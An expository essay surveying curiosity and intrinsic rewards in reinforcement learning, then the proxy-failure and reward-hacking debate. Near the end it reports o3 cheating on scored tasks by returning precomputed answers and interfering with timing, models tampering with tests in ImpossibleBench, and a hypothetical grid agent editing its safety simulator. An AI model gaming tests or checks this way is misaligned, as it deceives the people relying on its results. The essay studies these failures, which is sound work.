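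Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a weak learning method or a partial view of the world can have the same effect as a truly random television. A vole that can't see the wind, for example, would find rustling leaves as unpredictable as a coin toss.

One remedy is to predict only what the agent can affect. A neural network learns to identify which action the agent took between two successive screens. To do this it needs to represent the agent's own movements but not a television flickering in the corner. The agent then predicts the features this network has learned instead of the whole screen. Belikov's research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) calls this an easy workaround. But it stops working if the agent has a remote control, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric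 Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes. The picture then depends on the agent's actions, so representing it helps the network identify the action, and the agent can keep producing surprise by changing channels.

### Learning progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber changed the reward from the size of the error to its improvement:

i = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C measures how badly a model predicts the agent's history. If the agent begins by predicting 0.9 for the random television, its expected error is 0.41. As it learns to predict 0.5, the error falls to 0.25, and the agent receives a total reward of 0.16. After that, the old and new models have the same expected error, so the reward is zero.

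Schmidhuber gives the example of a world with red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains random noise. The agent soon learns to open red boxes, even ones it has never seen, because earlier red boxes led to progress. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone would find the blue boxes at least as attractive.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed the idea for robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). In *The Playground Experiment*, they and Andrew Whyte describe a physical robot that sought learning progress. It concentrated on situations neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and its activities grew more complex without a programmer setting the order.

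If an agent measures progress by comparing its error now with its error a minute ago, it can "improve" by walking from the television to a blank wall. Schmidhuber therefore requires that the agent's earlier and later models predict the same data. This isn't enough if the data consist only of the latest observation. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5, the screen turns white, and the agent raises its prediction to 0.75. Its error on that screen falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, which looks like progress, but its expected error on future screens rises to 0.31. An agent that keeps adjusting to the last screen in this way would earn reward from the television forever.

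The safest solution is to test both models on the agent's entire history, but the history keeps growing. An agent that re-tested each new model after every step would make about 500 billion predictions in a run of a million steps. Schmidhuber's own programs used only part of the history. A more recent method, in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), compares the model's current error with the error expected from an earlier version. It did better than other curiosity rewards in tests that included a 3D maze and Atari games, with and without added noise.

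Learning progress also has limits that better measurement can't remove. If a pattern is too hard for the agent's model at first, the agent makes no progress and gives up, even if it would have succeeded by persisting. The reward also disappears once the agent has learned everything it can, which would be a problem in the worm world, where the agent needed a recency bonus that never faded. And the agent may spend its time learning useless things. If it has an endless supply of red boxes, it will keep opening them whether or not the patterns help it do anything else.

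### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid most of the cost by giving the agent a different prediction problem. They create a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to copy its output on the screens the agent sees. The reward is the copying error:

i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

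The outputs of f are meaningless but always the same for a given screen. The error is therefore large mainly where f̂ has had little training, which makes it a rough measure of novelty. The television with two screens soon stops being rewarding because f̂ learns the right output for each. If a television shows new static every time, the reward fades only if training on some patterns of static also reduces the error on others.

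The method needs little extra computation and works with very large amounts of experience. But *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the reward, unlike a visit count, has no clear interpretation, and that nobody can predict how quickly it will fade.

Burda and colleagues tested the bonus on six Atari games in which points are rare. They compared it with a bonus for ordinary prediction error and with no bonus.

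| Game | Random-network bonus | Prediction-error bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents did worse with the prediction-error bonus than with no bonus. The researchers had made the game repeat the previous action at random to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, and this randomness had the same effect as a random television. An agent standing in a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next, so it went back and forth between the two rooms to keep earning the bonus.

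Once the random-network agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The bonus also didn't help much with long-term planning. In the first level, any of the four keys opens any of the six doors, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. The agent has to save two keys for the end, but opening nearer doors earns points at once, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

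### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for having control. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it observes next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions in state s. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action tells you about the result:

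I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term, an entropy, is high when many different results are possible. The second is high when the result remains uncertain after the agent has chosen its action. Empowerment is therefore greatest where the agent can reliably bring about many different results.

In the middle of an open grid, a vole with four moves can reach four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so only three results are possible and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The random television adds no empowerment, because no action affects the picture. A remote control that jumps to a random channel adds none either.

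A working remote control with ten buttons for ten channels offers log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of empowerment, which is more than the open field offers. Belikov compares an agent drawn to the remote with people who get hooked on computer games, where there is a lot to do and everything responds. An agent rewarded for empowerment is therefore vulnerable to responsive toys, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error is vulnerable to noise.

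Measuring empowerment only one step ahead can also miss real control. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and a lamp then lights up only if the choices differ. The first choice has no visible effect, and neither does the second have a predictable one if the agent has forgotten the first. Empowerment is therefore zero at each step but 1 bit over the two steps together. Looking further ahead solves this but takes more computation, since an agent with four actions has over a million possible sequences of ten. Practical programs usually estimate empowerment instead, for example from how well a network can predict the agent's actions given the states before and after them.

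### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

Burda and colleagues tested this view in a large-scale study. They trained agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes, rewarding them only for prediction error and never for the game score.

The agents also didn't receive a signal when a game ended, which can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. Burda and colleagues therefore treated death as just another event, followed by the start of a new game.

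In 70% of the Atari games, curious agents that predicted random features of the screen outscored agents that moved at random. The figure was 75% for curious agents that predicted features related to their own actions. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, they kept the ball in play for so long that the emulator malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours.

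Breakout shows why curiosity and score can go together. Each brick the ball destroys makes the remaining pattern less familiar and so harder to predict. When the agent loses its last life, the bricks return to the starting pattern, which it has seen many times. Curiosity thus rewards both hitting bricks and staying alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches score partly because game designers arrange their games so that players meet new challenges as they succeed.

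Few environments outside games are designed to reward curiosity. A robot that cleans the same corridor every night should score highly for a thoroughly familiar task. In a game, death sends the agent back to a boring place, and the agent can learn from this over thousands of lives. A vole killed by an owl that it approached out of curiosity cannot learn from the mistake. Even in games, curiosity does not always lead to high scores. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

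The study tested the television in a maze of nine rooms, where an agent received a reward only for reaching the last room. Without curiosity the agent never got there, but with curiosity it usually learned to get there every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

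### Whether exploration bonuses help across Atari games

By 2019, agents with curiosity bonuses had raised the record in Montezuma's Revenge several times. But these agents used different learning methods and very different amounts of training, so it was unclear how much the bonuses had contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) paired several bonuses with the same learning program, Rainbow, and tested them on 60 Atari games. They compared the results with those of an agent that explored only by making occasional random moves.

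In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses for estimated visit counts and for random-network error both reached averages near 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far above random moves. The newer bonus was no better than the older one. In six other games known for being hard to explore, there was no visible difference between the bonuses and random moves, except that random moves did better in Gravitar. Over all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt by about as much in others. These scores, from six games after 50 million frames, show how uneven the effects were:

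| Game | Random moves only | Visit-count bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Random-network bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 951 | 991 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 5,840 | 2,087 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 61 | 62 |

One objection is that the researchers had chosen the weight β and other settings to suit Montezuma's Revenge, so Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. The best weight for the visit-count bonus fell to a fifth of its earlier value, but neither bonus did better than random moves across the full set of games. Training for a billion frames didn't help in the hard games, except for the random-network bonus in Montezuma's Revenge.

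The most consistent gains came from a method that uses no bonus and instead adds adjustable noise to the weights of the agent's network. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), offers as a reason that this method changes how the agent explores but still trains it on the real score, whereas a bonus changes what the agent tries to maximise.

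Another comparison, *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), found better results for curiosity in the hard games, where bonuses often beat the paper's own method of making random actions last longer. But the bonuses also lost a lot of performance in the rest of its 57 games. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) tries to keep the benefit without the loss by constraining the bonus. Its agents were more likely to outperform agents trained on the score alone than were agents using the other exploration methods it tested. This is promising, but the method uses the score to limit curiosity, which gives up the idea that curiosity needs no information about fitness.

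### Failure modes and possible remedies

Belikov's 2026 agenda still treats a universal internal reward as an open problem, and it describes many ways for an agent to earn curiosity rewards without achieving much. Two agents that seek empowerment can send each other arbitrary messages. If one reliably echoes the other, a vocabulary of 16 words gives the sender log₂ 16 = 4 bits of control per message, even if the messages are useless. An agent rewarded for learning skills that an observer can tell apart may also find trivial solutions. In a circular field, it can assign each skill a thin slice of the circle and barely leave the centre.

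Novelty rewards can also fail because of how they are scaled. Programs often rescale rewards so that they have the same spread in each batch of experience. If an agent's behaviour becomes more repetitive, the rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, and the agent keeps receiving large rewards for novelty while it explores less and less.

Information gain, a relative of learning progress, can reward an agent endlessly for watching random events if the reward is for learning the current state of the world. Each throw of a fair die gives the agent log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about which face is up, so the agent can keep earning reward by throwing the die forever. A reward for learning how the world works avoids this problem because it fades once the agent knows that the die is fair.

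Combining rewards can help, since a reward for novelty would draw the agent with the thin slices away from the centre. But Belikov thinks the attraction of toys is "likely not solvable on agent's side" and proposes changing the environment. Every action would use energy, and an agent short of energy would move weakly and unpredictably. Hunger would then reduce its empowerment, so it would have a reason to look for food even though food earned no reward. Belikov has not yet run the experiment. If it works, it will show that empowerment can lead to foraging in a world where hunger reduces control. A designer would still have to make sure the world worked this way, or add a reward for food if it didn't.

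Similar problems arise if a developer uses internal rewards to train a language model to reason. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer, which requires an answer key. A developer without one could reward the model for agreeing with itself. Suppose the model attempts a problem ten times, answering 12 in seven attempts and 15 in the other three. Rewarding the majority answer makes 12 more likely next time. This helps if 12 is correct, but if the correct answer is 15, it makes the model wrong more often. The model could also earn the full reward by answering 12 to every problem. Rewarding it for surprising text instead would discourage such repetition, but would favor random strings of words over a good proof because they are more surprising.

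## The view that proxies become goals of their own and mislead

Some researchers think designers should expect failures like the random television and the language model that always answers 12. An agent learns to get its internal reward, and as it becomes more capable, it finds more ways to do so without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. Their arguments draw partly on human evolution and partly on mathematics.

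### Sweetness without sugar

In the early 1990s the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as fitness-maximisers. People like sugar because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit left more descendants, and they still like it where sugar is cheap and makes them ill. The desires for sex and status evolved in a similar way, and people now knowingly use contraception to have sex without reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels' model explains why selection would build in such desires, but it doesn't imply that they will keep increasing fitness when the environment changes.

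In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) warned that machine learning could have this problem too. Training adjusts a program until it scores well. If the resulting program itself searches for ways to reach a goal, that goal only needs to have been correlated with high scores during training. Human evolution is one of their examples.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added in a 2022 essay that while our ancestors could do little about their drives, the drives served fitness fairly well. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes. Soares expects something similar in AI, a "sharp left turn" in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,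 uses the example of sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured eating energy-rich food would be unlikely to predict that people would manufacture it.

The argument has these steps:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants.
2. The humans it produced want sweetness, sex and status for their own sake, including where they know that these won't lead to descendants.
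3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respect that matters, because it favours systems that score well without directly writing their goals.

On this view, a capable AI trained to achieve something will probably want other things that accompanied success in training, and will pursue them even where they no longer bring success.

A liking for sugar is an internal reward, so sucralose shows a gap between fitness and internal reward. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about a different gap, between the score used in training and the goal the trained program ends up with. A person's learned ambitions would be a closer comparison for that second gap. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the worry about proxies more directly than the worry about learned goals, and much of the dispute is about which worry it is meant to illustrate.

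### Whether training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the third step. He argues that each person learns from birth, through rewards and prediction errors, in whatever world they are born into, whereas the usual account says that evolution trained humans in the ancestral world and deployed them in the modern one. On his view, a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two separate training runs on different experience, so we should expect them to behave differently.

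Pope also thinks that evolution had an unusual handicap, because selection adjusts the genes only once per generation. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope considers it obviously dangerous for a developer to repeat this by building an inner learner whose reward leaves out human values, giving it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised.

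That is a good reply if the developer trains a single large model directly and can correct it along the way. It is weaker for the agents in this literature, because Singh and colleagues used an outer search to choose rewards, and in their boxes experiment the agents learned for at least 2 million steps under each candidate reward. The researchers had an advantage over evolution because they could inspect the winning reward and change the set of candidates. But anyone who designs rewards this way has less reason than most developers to dismiss the comparison with evolution.

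Steven Byrnes objects to the comparison on different grounds in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. When a developer trains an agent to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one that plays the game. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain the inner one, but the brain is itself a learning algorithm. Byrnes therefore thinks evolution is more like the programmer, who writes the learning method and the reward circuits, and a human lifetime is more like the training run. On this view, to predict what an AI will want, we should study how a brain's reward circuits shape what a person comes to want.

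This comparison isn't very reassuring for someone choosing internal rewards. In later writing, Byrnes imagines an engineer who gives people a drive to explore so they will learn their surroundings, then finds them indoors exploring a video game's world. The drive works as designed, but the engineer hadn't thought of video games. A designer who rewards curiosity faces the same problem even if natural selection and machine learning have nothing else in common.

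### Whether humans are a failure by evolution's measure

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that people don't consciously pursue fitness but denies that evolution failed. Humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by number of copies. The population has grown enormously even though contraception is at least 5,000 years old. If intelligence usually broke the link between desire and reproduction, we might have found the ruins of species that stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent. Cannell concedes that we could not have observed our own extinction, but we could have found traces of other species that died out this way.

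Commenting on the essay, TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. Suppose each copy of gene A makes its carrier breed slightly more but every member of the species breed slightly less, while gene B does the reverse. A will spread and B will disappear, even if the species dies out as a result. By this standard, people who could raise six children and choose to have one are plainly not maximising fitness. Cannell replies that the choice of measure is a detail so long as humans don't score zero.

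Both views can be right, since the size of the population suggests that inherited desires have been good proxies so far, and the deliberate use of contraception suggests that people pursue the desires rather than fitness. How worried a designer should be depends on whether an AI that departs from its intended goal would do somewhat less well than it could or would ruin everything. Cannell's evidence concerns the second possibility. Another commenter notes that groups with few children will shrink and others will replace them, so selection may eventually correct the departure. But the correction takes many generations, and a designer with a single powerful agent may not get to build another.

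Kaj Sotala disputes the second step of the argument as well as the first. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that it is misleading to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness and that they then stopped cooperating. Humans may have inherited a rule for wanting smaller families in forager-like conditions and larger ones in farmer-like conditions. If modern wealth resembles foragers' conditions, low birth rates follow from that rule. This explanation is speculative, but it shows that behaviour that lowers fitness today doesn't prove that a desire has become detached from its original function.

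The sides would count different things as evidence. Soares points to the fact that people understand fitness and don't pursue it. Cannell would be persuaded by a record of intelligent species that died out because they had too little interest in reproducing. Pope and Byrnes would rather look at learning systems themselves, and Pope asks whether methods for making language models behave well have stopped working when the models improved. By that standard, experiments in which a trained agent keeps pursuing a proxy in a changed environment are better evidence than the example of sucralose.

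### When a proxy leaves something out

The mathematical argument for this view doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose a vole divides ten hours a day between gathering food (a hours) and repairing its burrow (b hours), and its fitness is √a + √b. Each extra hour on a task therefore helps less than the one before. A designer who finds burrow repair hard to measure rewards only the hours spent gathering food.

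| Hours on food (the proxy) | Hours on the burrow | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the vole starts at one hour of food, pursuing the proxy at first improves its fitness. A designer who stopped watching at five hours would think the reward excellent. Beyond five hours, every gain in the proxy lowers fitness, and the last hour lowers it most.

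Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. Their designer cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. Pursuing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually drives fitness below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, as happens when each attribute has diminishing benefits or rising costs. Second, the attributes the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The vole doesn't meet the second condition because it can't spend less than zero hours on its burrow, so its fitness never falls below 3.16.

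Their example is a system that recommends articles or videos. The designer wants advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, and values the sum of the four. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't sum to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for those two and 7 each for the others, a total of 16. Moving to 5 for all four raises the total to 20, the highest possible. If the system keeps increasing the proxy, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others. The total is then about 14.1, less than the 16 it started with.

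Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave everything the proxy omits unchanged, so that gains in a suitable proxy are gains in fitness. This is difficult because the agent has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to keep updating the proxy to reward whatever currently matters most. When the vole has spent one hour on food, another hour is worth about three times as much to it as an hour of repairs, so the designer should reward food. At five hours the two are worth the same, and the designer should stop rewarding food. Updating the proxy works if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the designer can respond.

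This is consistent with the optimal reward problem, where the designer scores each candidate reward by the full fitness it produces. A designer who let the vole learn for long enough would measure a fitness of 3.16 and reject the food-only reward, but one who tested only slow learners might measure close to 4.47 and keep it.

### Proxies that no agent could exploit

One might hope to find a proxy that is safe however well the agent learns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. Reward hacking means doing well by the proxy and badly by the designer's real measure. They call a proxy hackable if there are any two policies that it ranks one way and fitness ranks the other:

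J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_fitness(π) < J_fitness(π′)

J is the expected total under each measure, and π and π′ are the two policies.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but raising the proxy score never makes the result worse for the owner.

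That second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Compare a robot that always cleans just the attic with one that cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine days in ten and otherwise does nothing. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9 on average, but they are worth 1 and 1.8 to the owner. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as fitness does, or if one of the two measures gives them all the same score. Limiting the agent to policies that score nearly the highest on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy always exists, though it may not be useful.

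Potential-based shaping passes the test because, from a given starting state, it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. Singh and colleagues were looking for rewards that change which behaviour is best, so the proxies that interested them all fail the test. The bonus in the worm world is hackable by this definition, yet it greatly raised fitness.

Skalse and colleagues note that a proxy can be hackable without being harmful. Under their definition, a pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if no agent would ever come across them. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote deliberately imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

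*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, the way the agent behaves before it optimises anything, and requires a proxy to correlate with fitness in the situations that policy leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, saying that hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy has lower fitness than the base policy. The vole that starts with one hour of food meets this definition, because its fitness falls from 4.00 to 3.16. This definition seems closer to what a designer wants to know, because it compares optimising the proxy with not optimising at all.

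### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Many proxies in this literature reward a step on the way to fitness, such as opening a box. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a world with three states to show how badly such a reward can mislead an agent. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of success. When it leaves, it reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward, and from there it returns to the common state.

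Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a one in a hundred chance of success. A full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 99 in fitness, or 0.97 per step. If the designer encourages progress by giving an internal reward of 5 in the intermediate state, a full round yields 105 in internal reward, about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state forever gets 5 per step. The agent will therefore stay there and lose 1 in fitness at every step, the worst possible result in this world, even though the bonus is only a twentieth of the goal's value. Marklund and colleagues prove that a much smaller confusion of means and ends has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to get back to.

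They also argue that a reward learned from human choices tends to contain this mistake. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that watches her may conclude that she likes vegetables.

The boxes world lacks the feature that makes proxies harmful, because an agent can't collect more reward for opening boxes by refusing to eat. Eating also comes straight after opening and brings more reward. The danger is greatest when a step towards the goal is easy to repeat and the goal isn't. For example, rewarding a research assistant for promising leads is more worrying than rewarding a vole for reaching the hedge on its way to a bramble, provided that the vole has to leave the hedge before it can be rewarded for reaching it again and the bramble is on the way.

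### How much a designer would have to specify

The most pessimistic result is about very capable agents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They compare a robot with random controls, which falls over and does no harm, with a superintelligent robot with a random goal, which rearranges the world to suit that goal. They define catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between these two, and reaching such an outcome requires competence.

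They then ask how many bits of information about the designer's wishes the reward must contain to keep the agent above the threshold. Their lower bound is

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the threshold, and u is what an agent typically achieves by optimising an arbitrary reward (the average plus half the standard deviation). p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

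If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, the bracket comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. The figure becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer and harder to bring about, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Describing one such record might take terabytes, and since any particular record is unlikely to be achievable, the designer might need to list millions or billions of them.

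The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of any other, which is hardly ever true. For example, someone who objects to one blackout will object to the next. The paper responds by grouping outcomes that have the same value, but its argument that the number stays huge assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. A broad group such as "the power stays on" should be much easier to achieve than one exact record of the future, so the bound shrinks. I think the theorem clearly explains what makes specification hard, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how hard it is.

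The grid example is persuasive even without the theorem. In it, an agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can forbid either trick after seeing it, but can't list all such tricks beforehand.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Provided that some uninformed policies turn out better than others, even very little information about the designer's wishes is enough for some reward, optimised moderately, to do better than acting without any information. The paper's bleak result applies only to a reward fixed in advance. A designer who can watch the agent and revise the reward is in a better position, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

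### When the designer is the limited one

Singh and colleagues assumed a limited agent and a designer who can measure fitness perfectly. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead assume that the designer is limited. She knows what she wants but makes mistakes in writing it down, and she writes it with only certain environments in mind. The agent should therefore treat the reward it receives as evidence about her wishes rather than a definition of them.

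In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, and it never occurs to her to mention lava. The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward which produces good behaviour in the test environment. If w is a possible set of true preferences, its probability given the reward she wrote is proportional to

exp(β w · φ) × P(w) / Z(w)

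P(w) is how likely those preferences were to begin with. The list φ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows Alice's reward in the test environment, and w · φ is how much she would value that route if w were her preferences. β reflects how competent a designer the robot takes her to be, and Z(w) corrects for preferences that would make every possible reward look good.

Suppose the test route crosses eight squares of dirt, one of grass and no lava. The lava weight is then multiplied by zero, so Alice's reward gives no evidence about it. If weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely before, they still are. The robot now meets a square of lava on the shortest route. That route is worth 3 points without counting the lava, and a detour is worth 2. If the robot uses the average lava weight, 0, it drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the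 robot choose the route with the best worst case. The lava route could be worth as little as −7, so the robot takes the detour.

The experiments used grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that inferred Alice's wishes entered the lava less often than robots that took her reward literally. Inferring her wishes also helped when the robot had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava, because one of them read lava as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still mostly avoided lava when Alice's reward was based directly on those numbers. It did worse when the reward relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the program often mistook lava for something familiar.

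A robot that uses this method assumes the worst about anything new, so it will also avoid a pot of gold and would be terrible at exploring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask its designer instead. The method also needs a set of possible preferences that includes something close to the true ones, and they tested it only on rewards that are weighted sums of features. But it answers part of the worry about proxies because, unlike a vole with a sweet tooth, an agent built this way has a reason to stop pursuing a proxy in situations its designer never considered.

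### Rat tails, dopamine and peacocks

When French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for rat tails in 1902, people cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a single mechanism explains such cases in institutions, brains and ecology. Something with a goal, which they call a regulator, rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy. This favours whatever raises the proxy most easily, which makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

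In Hanoi the regulator was the colonial government. In the brain, dopamine helps mark what is worth repeating, and addictive drugs raise it without supplying anything the body needs. Peahens choose mates by their tails, which pressures males to grow impressive tails whether or not they are healthy. John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial. A male with too large a tail gets eaten, which limits how far tail size can diverge from health.

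The peacock is the least convincing of these cases. An official in Hanoi could say that the policy had failed because it had a purpose, but natural selection has no purpose against which to judge a tail. If other females also like long tails, a peahen who chooses a long-tailed mate will have attractive sons and more grandchildren, even if tail length is unrelated to health. Whether the proxy has failed depends on what we decide it was for, as in the argument about whether humans are an evolutionary success.

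In one of the replies published with the article, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argued that a varied and changing population of agents limits proxy failure because no single way of exploiting a measure takes over. This is plausible for schools or species, and it suggests that a designer might do better with several internal rewards than with one, though several won't help much if they all omit the same thing.

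### Reward hacking in language models

Developers often train language models to write programs by rewarding them when automatic tests pass. The tests are a proxy for working software. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. Asked to make a program faster, o3 found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timing. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see how the research tasks were scored.

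When METR described this kind of cheating to o3 and asked whether it followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times. In this respect, o3 seems much like a person who understands what contraception does. But the answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they don't show that o3 was considering the user's intentions while it cheated.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) made cheating easier to count by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these tasks. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and o3, so these rates describe models from 2025.

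The results show that a proxy used in training can lead a capable system to do things its developers didn't want and its users would reject. They don't settle whether passing tests has become a goal of the model's own. Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions reduced cheating greatly on the shorter tasks but much less on the larger ones. If passing the tests were the model's overriding goal, it should have ignored the instructions on both. A mere bad habit might well produce this pattern.

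## Whether more capable agents still gain from a separate internal reward

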